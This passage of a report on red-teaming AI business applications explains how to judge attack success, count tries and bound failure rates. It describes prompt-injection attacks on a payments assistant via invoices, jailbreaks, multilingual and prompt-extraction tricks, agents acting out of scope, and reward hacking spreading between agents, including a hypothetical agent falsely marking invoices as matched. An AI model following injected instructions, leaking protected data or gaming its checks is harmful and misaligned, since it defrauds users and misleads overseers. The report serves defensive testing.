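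In one test of the banking assistant, Promptfoo wrote a note on an invoice to redirect the payment to someone called Alice. The assistant chose Alice as the payee, then asked the user to confirm before the test ended. Zhou and colleagues rightly counted this as a failed attack because no money had moved. But the invented payments assistant doesn't ask anyone to confirm payments under £1,000, so it would have sent the money after the same mistake. Test results should include near misses like this. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, records whether the agent fell for the attack separately from whether the final harm occurred.

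The failures are also weak evidence of how secure the banking assistant is. For planted attacks, each tool could place one piece of text per run and got no feedback on what the assistant did with it. When an attack failed, Zhou and colleagues concluded only that the tool did not achieve it under those conditions.

### Who decides whether an attack worked

| Judge | Most useful for | Common errors |
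|---|---|---|
| People | Unclear or specialist cases | Disagreeing with each other, or trusting a reassuring opening sentence |
| Fixed rules | Exact text, such as a planted password | Missing the same information in other words |
| Models | Large numbers of written answers | Missing real harm, or counting harmless answers as successes |
| System-state checks | Payments, emails and changed records | Missing effects that nobody wrote a check for, or counting ones that were there before the test |

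Judges that apply fixed rules are consistent, but they can repeat the same error. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a jailbreak that scored zero on every model under a rule that searched for set phrases, and as high as 43% under another judge. In a second example, a jailbreak worked on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but on 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge. A company choosing between the two models on this evidence would have picked Haiku under the first judge and Sonnet under the second.

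Model judges can handle rewording, but their quality varies widely. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 responses. A model trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful responses, though about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. Three small general-purpose models caught between 6% and 65%. Gao then took harmful answers that these three had correctly identified and added only a sentence of refusal at the start. The models reversed between 39% and 88% of those verdicts, and the same change misled a human annotator twice.

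Gao used small models and did not tune their instructions, and newer judges can do much better. In *RedDarwin* (2026), a model judge agreed with one person on 95 of 100 responses and with another on 96. In *SynChain* (2026), a judge that read agents' logs agreed with people on 96 of 100 runs, and all four errors were failed attacks that it counted as successes. But a buyer can't assume that every recent model judges well. *ATTCK-R* (2026) tested three judges on the same 279 conversations, and they scored 86%, 66% and 62% on a measure that penalises both missed violations and false alarms.

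An attacking model should not judge whether its own attacks succeeded. In a study by the security firm Lasso, attacking agents reported 303 successes, but 155 were false, and they missed 30 real ones. According to TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model in AI security* (2026), relying on their reports would have given a success rate of about 42% instead of the true 25%. Lasso's Michael Sromin recommends planting a secret and searching for an exact match. He says this has "zero judgment error", but the search would miss a planted price of £950 if the assistant wrote it out in words.

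Checks on the system's state are usually the best choice for payments, but someone has to write them carefully. Suppose the payments company's check looks for money sent to an account that is not on file. If the assistant first saves the attacker's account as the supplier's new one, the check will find nothing wrong. The check should therefore use the list of accounts from before the run. ANGLER also confirms before each run that the harmful result has not already happened. Testers also need to confirm that the attack email was delivered, since a lost email looks the same as an attack that the assistant resisted.

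Whichever judge is used, people should label a sample of the results themselves and compare their labels with the judge's. The sample should include attacks that the judge marked as failures, because checking only the marked successes can't reveal a successful attack that the judge missed. Even a small error rate matters when few attacks succeed.

### Why one try is not enough

Language models can respond differently to the same prompt because they usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but turning it down to zero reduces the variation without eliminating it. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that verdicts flipped 7.8% of the time on average at a temperature of zero, compared with 19.4% at a temperature of one. Testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of prompts, and the study recommends testing each at least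 three times.

In *GreyZone*'s main comparison, Promptfoo failed all three times to obtain the confidential memo, but it succeeded in a separate run described in the case study. When the target was a coding agent's password-like credentials, Promptfoo succeeded in two of its three main runs and failed in the case study. The case studies may have used different settings, but anyone who saw only one run of either attack could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

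Three tries are a minimum for sorting prompts into safe and unsafe. They are too few for an attack that could move money, because an attack that works one time in ten will usually fail all three tries, and a criminal can send the invoice again.

### Letting an agent run the exercise

Dreadnode's system automates the set-up as well as the attacks. An operator describes the goal in ordinary language, and an agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, writes the test script, runs it, scores the responses and drafts the findings. It can also disguise a request in more than 450 ways, for example by translating or encoding it. The agent rates each finding's severity and labels it with the relevant entries from OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST.

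Dheekonda and colleagues tried this on Meta's Llama Scout, a language model, with 68 goals involving harmful content or bias. The agent used three attack methods, with four kinds of disguise or none, and made 674 attacks totaling 7,727 trials. The assessment took about three hours, and the operator wrote no code. The results included ransomware that looked functional, a phishing email and detailed self-harm instructions. Some requests succeeded without disguise.

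The paper's headline success rate is 85%, but the system classed only 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks. Another 20 achieved part of the goal, and 253 ended in refusals. The 85% matches the 573 findings divided by the 674 attacks, and 152 of those findings were of low severity. The same model, Kimi K2, was also both attacker and judge. Even 59.5% would be a serious result for Llama Scout, but a business should ask for the counts behind any percentage like this.

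People still have to decide what to test, what the findings mean and which risks are acceptable. The system lets them correct its verdicts, then recalculates the totals. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can misunderstand an objective, and they did not compare its choice of attacks with an expert's. They also tested a model that produced text. The payments company would spend much of its effort building a copy of the application with a dummy bank and believable invoices, and the three hours do not include that work.

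### The software around the models

The rest of an application's harness, the software that includes the system prompt, can change results even more than the prompt does. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, both alone and inside five scientific agents. An adaptive attack succeeded on 2% of requests when GPT-5.5 ran alone, but on 38% to 60% when it ran inside an agent. With GPT-5.2, one agent raised the success rate of requests without a jailbreak from 2% to 72%, while another lowered the success rate of the adaptive attack from 56% to 36%.

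Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once and do not know which parts of the software caused the changes. But adding a harness changed the results substantially in both directions, so a supplier's test of the bare model could overstate or understate the risk.

Results also depend on the harness, the software that runs the attacking model. Lasso ran 1,000 attacks with five models, changing only the harness that each model used. Kimi K2.6 succeeded 22 times in one harness and once in the other, where it averaged one message per attack instead of 14. According to TechTalks, the cause was a translation layer that the second harness needed to work with other companies' models. Testing with only that harness would have made the targets look much safer than they were. A simple precaution is to run the attacking tool first on a deliberately weakened copy of the application, because a tool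 that can't break the copy provides very little evidence that the real application is safe.

### What to record for each finding

An engineer who did not take part in the attack should be able to repeat it from the record. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) recommends keeping each tool call with its exact request, the files or addresses it touched, the time and a pointer to the raw log. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) attaches the exact exchange that established the finding. A screenshot of the assistant's final answer is not enough, especially if the harm was a payment that does not appear in that answer.

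The record should count the attempts it took to find an attack separately from repeat runs of the finished version, because an attack that first worked on its twelfth version may work nearly every time after that. The company should also set the severity itself. Dreadnode's system bases severity on the type of goal and how fully the target complied, but those factors don't show whether the bank would return the money.

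This finding comes from the invented session at the start of the section.

| Item | Invented finding: an invoice changes a supplier's bank details |
|---|---|
| Version | Launch copy, build 14, with the supplier's exact model version and system prompt 9. |
| Settings | Launch temperature. Mail filter on. Automatic payments under £1,000 on. Permission to edit supplier records on. |
| Attacker and route | A criminal using a real supplier's mailbox, who sends an invoice as an attachment. |
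| Input | The exact email and attachment, saved with the record. The invoice is for £900, gives a new account number and claims that finance has approved the change. |
| Output | The assistant saved the new account number and paid £900 into it. Its summary said that it had paid the invoice and did not mention the change. The full log is attached. |
| Number of tries | Eleven earlier versions failed, with one try each. This version succeeded in 6 of 20 identical runs. Without the new account number and the claim, the invoice was paid correctly in all 20 runs. |
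| Judge | A check of the dummy bank's records against the supplier accounts on file before each run. A tester also read all 40 logs and confirmed that every email had arrived. |
| Consequence | The company loses £900 and still owes the real supplier. No clerk sees the payment, and later invoices from that supplier would go to the same account. |
| Severity | Critical. It achieves attack goal 1, for which the pass mark allows no successes. |

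## What tests of business applications have found

Companies rarely publish the results of test attacks on their own AI applications. The largest public collection of such tests comes from Singapore, where a government programme pairs companies with outside testing firms. Its reports describe what failed and how, but give almost no failure rates. Most published rates come from tests of models doing simulated office work, and companies that sell security products ran several of those tests.

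### Singapore's pilot and sandbox

IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, AI Verify Foundation, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025 and matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports the findings. Sixteen of the 17 applications were in production, although seven of those were in beta or open only to a limited group. Twelve served staff rather than the public, and twelve kept a person in the loop. Few were agents, so the pilot provides little evidence about an assistant that sends payments without a clerk's involvement.

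The testers rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check the content that public-facing applications produced. Most built test data for each specific use, and many added red-teaming or simulated conversations.

The Global AI Assurance Sandbox followed in July 2025. It provides guidance, introductions and some funding, but no test environment. By May 2026, AI Verify Foundation (2026) had counted 30 tested applications. That total appears to include the pilot, because the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 pilot cases and 13 newer ones.

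Under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, test results stay confidential to the deployer and the tester, the public write-ups leave them out, and nobody certifies the application. Testing firms may use the programme to find customers. Both sides therefore have reasons to prefer a flattering account, so the faults they admit are more credible than their general praise. The write-ups can't be used to estimate how often business applications fail.

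AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes a test in which PRISM Eval, a French testing firm, sent about 27,000 hostile prompts to Changi Airport's public chatbot. The write-up gives no success rate, so outsiders can learn little from it despite the test's size. PRISM Eval's tool measures the average number of steps needed to get an unwanted answer, but the industry has not agreed on what average counts as robust enough.

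Another firm, AIDX, tested a customer service chatbot with 680 attacks, made by applying ten attack methods to each of 68 starting questions. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) shows the results only in disguised form. It also reports that the testers found a success rate hard to interpret without a comparison. AIDX ran the same attacks on the underlying model, which at least showed whether the application's own safeguards helped, and a deployer can make the same comparison at little cost.

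### Two finance cases from the sandbox

City Developments Limited, a Singapore property group, has a chatbot that answers managers' questions about its residential, commercial, hotel and finance data. Each manager may see only some of this data. AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights* describes how the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested the chatbot before launch, using seven accounts with different permissions.

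Direct attacks mostly failed. In a fresh session, the chatbot also refused an indirect request for data that the account was not allowed to see, but it complied with the same request after the testers had asked several legitimate questions. A long conversation alone did not defeat the safeguard. The testers also offered partly correct information, which the chatbot sometimes confirmed or corrected from restricted data.

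An agent was supposed to check each user's role and block forbidden requests before any data was retrieved. The successful attacks suggest that this check depended on how the agent interpreted the conversation. If the database itself had denied the account access, the attacks would have failed however the question was worded.

Knovel found accuracy problems too. The chatbot sometimes answered "unknown" when the figure existed, and it gave the average remaining lease of one property as both 0.02 and 0.0177 years. The write-up treats this difference as more than rounding, although 0.0177 rounds to 0.02.

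City Developments then repaired the chatbot, and a second round of tests confirmed that the access fault was gone and the figures agreed. Only this second round revealed that the repair had also made the chatbot refuse to explain how it reached its answers, which it had explained properly before.

The exercise covered about 1,000 interactions and took Knovel roughly 240 hours, including the retest. The write-up does not report how many attacks succeeded, so it shows that the fault existed but reveals little about how often a manager would have encountered it. The invented payments company could still use the method. If its assistant keeps earlier emails in its context, testers should send several honest invoices from a supplier's mailbox before the fraudulent one.

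A second case more closely resembles the payments assistant. Earlybird's agents read invoices and receipts from email, write entries in a company's ledger and match them to bank transactions. They also remember earlier matches, so they can skip fresh analysis of familiar transactions. An attacker who corrupted that memory could affect later transactions as well as the first one.

Knovel tested the system with blurred and rotated documents, and with documents containing malicious instructions. AI Verify Foundation's *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting* reports that the system kept isolated hostile documents from affecting later work. The system's memory was fairly hard to manipulate because financial inputs have a fixed structure with little room for free text. This is encouraging for designers of payments assistants, since an account number field that accepts only digits can't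 carry an instruction.

But the exercise used only about 100 documents, including the ordinary ones, while the payments assistant would read 40,000 emails each month. The write-up gives no success or accuracy rates. Earlybird also keeps people in charge of financial approvals, so its result does not support automatic payments.

### An accuracy test at Singapore Airlines

Singapore Airlines tested its search assistant with IMDA and the testing firm Resaro in an exercise separate from the pilot. The assistant answers travel questions on the airline's public website, using the airline's own documents. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* explains that the partners focused on wrong and incomplete answers because they judged that existing safeguards already dealt with attacks. The exercise therefore provides no new evidence about attacks.

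Resaro used 2,800 questions. Software generated about two thirds of them, and the rest were altered versions of the airline's own test questions, with changes such as misspellings and synonyms. A model split each answer, and the correct answer to the same question, into separate factual claims. A judge model then compared the two lists and produced three scores:

- Precision is the share of the assistant's claims that the correct answer supports.
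- Recall is the share of the correct answer's claims that the assistant included.
- The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose the correct answer to a question about travelling with a dog contains four claims. The assistant makes three claims, and two of them are right. Its precision is 67%, its recall is 50%, and its F1 score is 57%.

Resaro next tested the parts of the application separately, checking whether the search had found the right documents and whether the answer stuck to them. A wrong answer based on the right document needs a different fix from one based on an irrelevant document, and the F1 score alone can't distinguish the two.

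Resaro published the method without the airline's scores. It acknowledged that the method did not account for answers that vary between runs and gave every claim equal weight. Equal weighting would be a serious flaw in the payments example. An assistant that read an invoice's amount, currency and date correctly but got the account number wrong would score 75%, even though the money would go to the wrong account.

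### Attacks in other languages

A safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. The security firm Vulcan sent a manufacturer's internal chatbot more than 800 test cases each in English and Chinese. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025), attacks in Chinese succeeded nearly twice as often. In one example, the testers asked the chatbot to complete a line of code that would reveal sales commissions. It refused in English, but in Chinese it listed the rates and asked the user to keep them confidential.

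The write-up does not give either success rate, so "nearly double" could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. Vulcan used its own model to judge the attacks by whether the response served the attacker's goal. A model can invent believable commission rates, so such a judge needs the real figures to tell a leak from a fabrication.

The volume of test messages also unintentionally set off the manufacturer's protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with requests, and temporarily shut down the chatbot's interface. When planning a test, testers should agree a sending rate with whoever runs that protection.

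IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) found a more extreme difference between languages. Over 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated applications in seven challenges, using English and regional languages. One participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to break an application in English, but in Khmer the same application revealed the protected data as soon as the participant asked whether it knew any special words.

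This comparison involves one person and one application, and IMDA released it as an initial observation. If the participant attacked in English first, practice may have helped in Khmer. The comparison is still a good reason to test every language in which outsiders can write to an application.

Some of the successful attacks needed no technical skill. Participants asked an application to repeat its starting instructions word for word, claimed to be its owner, or proposed a game in which each side shared a secret. These tricks worked on applications with weak security. IMDA also saw the same prompt fail once and succeed another time. The applications were simulated, so the results don't establish how many live ones are equally weak. A payments company could still try all three tricks in an afternoon, in each language its suppliers use.

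### How often attacks on office agents succeed

Several 2026 tests measured how often prompt injection succeeded against agents doing simulated office work. The most recent is *FrontierBreach*, published in November by PromptArmor, which sells AI security services. PromptArmor took tasks from GDPval, a set of realistic professional tasks, and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in real products. In one type of task, an agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attacker's goals include stealing data and installing ransomware.

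Other companies' tests found higher rates among the better models. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), of the software company StackOne, built AgentRedBench around requests that leave unclear what the user has authorised. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026), produced for the AI security company Alice, tested agents in seven industries.

Developers can also report results for their own models. VentureBeat describes figures that Anthropic published in February for Claude Opus 4.6, broken down by type of work and number of attempts.

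| Test | Who ran it | What it covered | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierBreach, November 2026 | PromptArmor | 22 models doing professional tasks | 2.4% to 91.4% |
| ENT-IPI Bench, August 2026 | Alice | 8 models in 147 workplace scenarios | Over 50% for every model |
| AgentRedBench, June 2026 | Dingeto and Leeney | 8 models in 215 scenarios, using 24 business services | 32% to 81%, without an added guard |
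| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Anthropic | One model operating a graphical interface | 17.8% on the first try and 78.6% by the 200th, without safeguards |

These rates can't be ranked against each other because the tests used different attacks, tasks and definitions of success. Within FrontierBreach, the rate clearly depended on the model. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate and Grok 4.5 the highest, while GPT-6 Astra (7.6%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (10.0%) fell between them.

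A newer version of a model is not always safer. Attacks succeeded against Kimi K3 31.4% of the time and against the later Kimi K3.1 Pro 50.0% of the time. For Grok, the success rate fell from 91.4% for version 4.5 to 33.3% for version 4.7. A business that changes its model can't assume that the old test result still applies, even if it stays with the same supplier.

The best scores are based on only a few successful attacks. PromptArmor's percentages are all consistent with 210 results per model, which would make Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% five successful attacks. PromptArmor gives that model a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points either way, so its lead over Gemini 4 Argon, at 4.3%, may be chance. All the models ran at medium effort, but a deployer may use another setting.

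PromptArmor has a commercial interest in alarming results, and it promotes the benchmark partly on the attacks' high success rates against leading models. That interest doesn't invalidate the attacks, but the figures measure how often skilled attackers succeed with methods chosen because they work, against agents that lack a particular company's permissions and payment limits. The payments company could use FrontierBreach to narrow its choice of models, but it would still have to test the assistant.

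Anthropic's figures vary just as much within a single model. In a restricted coding environment, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without added safeguards. A buyer who saw only that result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the same model operate a graphical interface. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the exact rates are out of date.

### The 2025 competitions and what came after

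*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a month-long public competition to attack AI agents running on 22 leading models of the time. Participants made 1.8 million attacks and caused over 60,000 policy violations, or roughly one for every 30 attacks. Every agent failed at least once, according to *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the competition.

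The success rate of attacks in the competition was about 3%. The organisers then used the competition's data to build a benchmark, on which attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The benchmark figure does not mean that almost any attack would work on almost any agent, though people sometimes quote it that way. The more lasting finding is that many successful attacks also worked on other models, so a criminal need not develop an attack against the exact model a business uses. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic was still reporting results on the benchmark in May 2026.

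The other study, by Nasr and colleagues in October 2025, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Those rates apply to particular defences from 2025, but a supplier's claim that its filter stops known attacks deserves the same suspicion, since an attacker who can study the filter will write new attacks.

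Later results show lower attack success rates for some models, but they don't show that persistence has stopped working. Gray Swan, an AI security company, reports results for 13 models, all from late 2025 or earlier, in a three-week competition that appears to be the one NIST described. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The standard was demanding, since an attack counted only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Attacks continued to succeed at a roughly constant rate until the competition ended.

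In Anthropic's February tests of a defence under similar pressure, attackers using the graphical interface succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt with safeguards on, compared with 78.6% without them. The safeguards were worth having, but if the payments assistant's defences performed like that, a criminal who could send it 200 emails would be a serious problem. Limiting each sender's attempts would help, as would a bank interface that doesn't rely on the model.

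### Damage without an attacker

Attack tests can miss agents that cause harm while doing ordinary work. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey of 202 technology and security leaders. Of these, 65% said that agents at their organisations had acted outside their intended scope, and 29% reported a measurable impact. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates produced the survey for Cequence Security, which has an interest in the problem looking large.

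The 65% is a share of organisations, so it gives no failure rate per agent or per task. A company that runs hundreds of agents has many more chances to see one go wrong than a company with a single chatbot. The figure also includes only behaviour that respondents noticed and judged to be out of scope. Just over 46% said they could not easily produce a full record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days, so they may have missed some incidents.

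The answers about permissions are more useful to a deployer. About 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents the minimum access required for their work. A business can check whether its own agents have too much access by comparing their permissions with the actions they have taken in the past month.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security vendor Cyera, collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. These cases can suggest what to test, but they can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents did similar work without causing damage.

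The payments company could look for such faults by running last month's invoices, with no attacks added, through a copy of the assistant connected to a dummy bank. Staff would then compare every payment and every changed record with what the clerks did.

### Faults that arise between agents

Agents that behave well alone may behave differently together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, presents evidence that reward hacking can arise and spread in groups of AI agents. Reward hacking means exploiting a task's scoring instead of doing the task properly. Vaid, of Harvard Business School, holds equity in a start-up that simulates businesses with many agents.

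Suppose the payments company adds a second agent to check the first one's work. The first agent finds that it can clear its queue by marking unmatched invoices as matched, and the second begins to do the same. To catch this, the company would need to test the agents together, for example by planting one that cheats in a copy of the system and watching what the other does.

The rules that agents work under can also cause harm. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, kept the agents and their task the same and changed only one rule. Three agents each held some resources and chose how much to contribute to a shared target. If they fell short, the rule determined which agent was eliminated: the poorest, the richest, one chosen at random or one chosen by vote. Under a fifth version of the rule, no agent was eliminated until the end, when all three were eliminated if the target was still unmet.

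Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models. Changing only the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most harmful for four of the other models, so a rule that works well with one model may need retesting when the company changes supplier.

In a single-round test with GPT-5.1, changing the wording to name the agent that would bear the loss raised how often the group eliminated that agent from 22% to 81%, even though the payoffs stayed the same. In longer games, hiding the agent's identity helped only temporarily, because the agents worked out the rule from earlier eliminations.

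This was a simple game with models that newer ones have surpassed, and none of its percentages apply to accounts work. The method is easier to apply there, because deployers often write such rules themselves. The payments company might tell its agents that if the month's accounts fail to balance, it will suspend the agent that reads invoices. Before using that instruction, it could run the same month-end job many times with it and many times without it, and check whether it leads the other agents to leave errors that the invoice reader would be blamed for.

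## What a red-team result proves, in numbers

A red team that repeatedly takes £900 from the invented payments assistant has proved that the theft is possible, but 300 failed attempts only put an upper limit on how often similar attacks succeed.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe one use of red-teaming as a kind of "existence proof", which needs a good example and no statistics. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if testers would wrongly confirm a success 1% of the time, a confirmed success is up to 100 times as likely from a system that can fail as from one that can't. When failures are rare, a clean result is almost equally likely from either system. It therefore can't settle whether failure is possible, but it can help estimate how often failure happens.

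### What a clean result rules out

Suppose that every attack has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that the attacks are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help to predict the result of another. One attack fails with probability 1 − p, so n attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p that would make a clean run happen only 5% of the time:

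```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

If 300 independent attacks on the payments assistant all fail, the attack success rate could still be as high as 0.99%.

A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is roughly 3 ÷ n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983, under the title *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

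| Independent attacks, all failed | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The bound is the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well. It is not a best guess of the true rate, which may be zero. It also does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on what the company had reason to believe before the test.

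The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to any number of successful attacks. One success in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. The invented finding, in which a fraudulent invoice worked in 6 of 20 runs, is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 54%. That range is wide, but the engineers can start on a repair without narrowing it.

### What an attacker gains by trying again

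An attack with a 1% success rate is likely to work at least once if someone can try it enough times. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 1% a try, that chance is 63% for 100 tries and 98% for 392. So the payments company could run 300 test attacks without one succeeding and still face a criminal who has a 63% chance of success with 100 emails.

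More testing is an expensive way to close that gap. The company would need about 5,840 clean tests to show, at 95% confidence, that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. If it could hold each attacker to five tries, its existing 300 tests would show, at the same confidence, that the chance is at most 4.9%. A limit on attempts is hard to enforce against someone with several mailboxes, but it would probably cost less than another 5,500 tests.

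Suppliers can make the same model look more or less safe by changing how they count attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions in an internal test that averaged over single queries. Gray Swan's attacks, run against a version with safeguards on, had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts at a scenario, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the 0.21% chance of success implied by the internal test, at least one of 15 would succeed only about 3% of the time, so Gray Swan probably also used harder attacks.

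An average success rate is also a poor predictor of how many goals attackers will achieve if they keep trying. Suppose attackers pursue 100 goals against each of two assistants, and an average of 1% of tries succeed against each. Against the first assistant, every goal has a 1% chance of success on each try, while against the second, one goal succeeds every time and the rest never do. After 100 tries at each goal, attackers will have achieved about 63 goals against the first assistant and only one against the second.

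Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Llama 2 chat models. As they raised the temperature, the average success rate of a single try stayed near 20% over most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose. Some requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small one, and a small chance adds up over many tries. A company should therefore ask for results by attack goal, with the number of tries for each.

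### When two success rates are comparable

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of rates is sound when the rates estimate the same kind of quantity and each test measures that quantity accurately. A medical trial would fail the first condition if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. They found the same flaw in well-cited work on jailbreaks.

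In their main case, Huang and colleagues reported that a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, against 31% for an established method called GCG. For each request, the new method generated 392 responses, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG had one response per request. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would almost always succeed at least once in 392 tries, so the gap between 89% and 31% doesn't show whether the new method is better.

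Repeating a request can be a strong attack by itself. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. A testing firm that advertises a clever attack should be able to say how much better it works than repeating the request.

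A success rate can also mislead when the test requests ask for things the rules allow. The same set of 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of a supplier's rules would forbid. Of its ten requests about political activity, only one clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy forbade. If the payments company's supplier tested "fraud" with questions about how invoices work, a high success rate would mean very little.

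Even a fair comparison needs far more tests than a simple bound on one system's failure rate. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 tests of each system. Small gaps between models in a test such as FrontierBreach may therefore be due to chance. The payments company has the same problem if it wants to show that a new mail filter has halved an already low failure rate.

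### How judge errors change the rate

A judge that makes mistakes changes the measured success rate in a predictable way. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for tests with one try per goal:

```
measured rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate)
              + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))
```

Suppose that 2% of attacks on the payments assistant really succeed, and that the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 1,000 attacks there are 20 successes, of which the judge catches 18. It also flags 49 of the 980 failures. The report will show 67 successes, or 6.7%, most of them false. With the same judge, an assistant that resisted every attack would still show a success rate of about 5%.

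The formula can also be reversed to estimate the true rate from the measured one. The true rate is the measured rate minus the false-flag rate, divided by the catch rate minus the false-flag rate: (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 2%. When success is rare, a small error in the false-flag rate can change this estimate a lot. If the judge's real false-flag rate were 6%, the same 6.7% would give a true rate of only 0.8%. Someone at the company would do better to read all 67 flagged logs, which might take an afternoon.

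More tries make a false success more likely. If the judge's errors are independent, 15 tries against a perfectly safe assistant will produce at least one false success 54% of the time.

Missed successes matter more when the result is clean. If the judge catches 90% of successes and flags none in 300 attacks, the upper bound on the true success rate rises only from 1.0% to 1.1%. But one of the small models in Gao's comparison of judges caught just 6% of harmful responses. With a judge that weak, the same result would raise the upper bound to about 17%.

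A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still report different attack success rates for them when the true rates are the same. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed 50% of the time on both systems, and the judge classifies about 80% of the responses from each correctly. It reports success rates of 60% and 46% because it makes different kinds of error on each system. They recommend publishing the judge's error rates separately for each system, which few jailbreak studies do.

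### Near-duplicate attacks

The number of attacks can overstate how much a team has tested. Suppose the 300 emails consist of 30 fraudulent invoices, each in ten versions that differ only in supplier name or minor wording. If the assistant resists one version, it will probably resist the other nine, so those nine tests add less evidence than nine new invoices would.

Survey statisticians correct for this with a design effect:

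```
design effect = 1 + (group size − 1) × correlation
```

The correlation is 0 if results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if all tests in a group always have the same result. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Dividing 300 by 1.9 gives about 158 effective tests, and the upper bound rises from 1.0% to 1.9%.

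That answer is approximate. The design effect corrects the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no successes, and 158 is not a count of real tests. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate differ between groups. For this example the model gives a bound of about 1.4%, so the shortcut is too cautious here.

The correlation is a bigger problem than the choice of formula. The company can't estimate it from a run with no successes, because the results don't vary, so it would have to borrow a value from an earlier test or assume a cautious one. In the worst case, all ten versions always give the same result, so the 300 emails amount to 30 tests and the bound is 9.5%. The testers would do better to write more distinct invoices than to argue about the correlation.

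### How much a clean result should change a belief

The finance director has to decide whether to launch, and an upper bound doesn't say how much more confident to be. Kaur approaches this by comparing two possible failure rates, one unacceptable and one acceptable. Suppose the assistant's rate is either 1% or 0.5%. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of seeing it at 1% divided by the chance of seeing it at 0.5%:

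```
likelihood ratio = ((1 − 0.01) ÷ (1 − 0.005))^n
```

The director starts with odds that the rate is the unacceptable one, then multiplies them by this ratio. With 520 clean tests the ratio is 0.073, so even odds become about 14 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. But if the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same 520 tests give a ratio of 0.77, and the probability of the unacceptable rate falls only from 50% to 44%.

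Kaur calculates from this how many clean tests each conclusion requires. In the last three rows, the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one.

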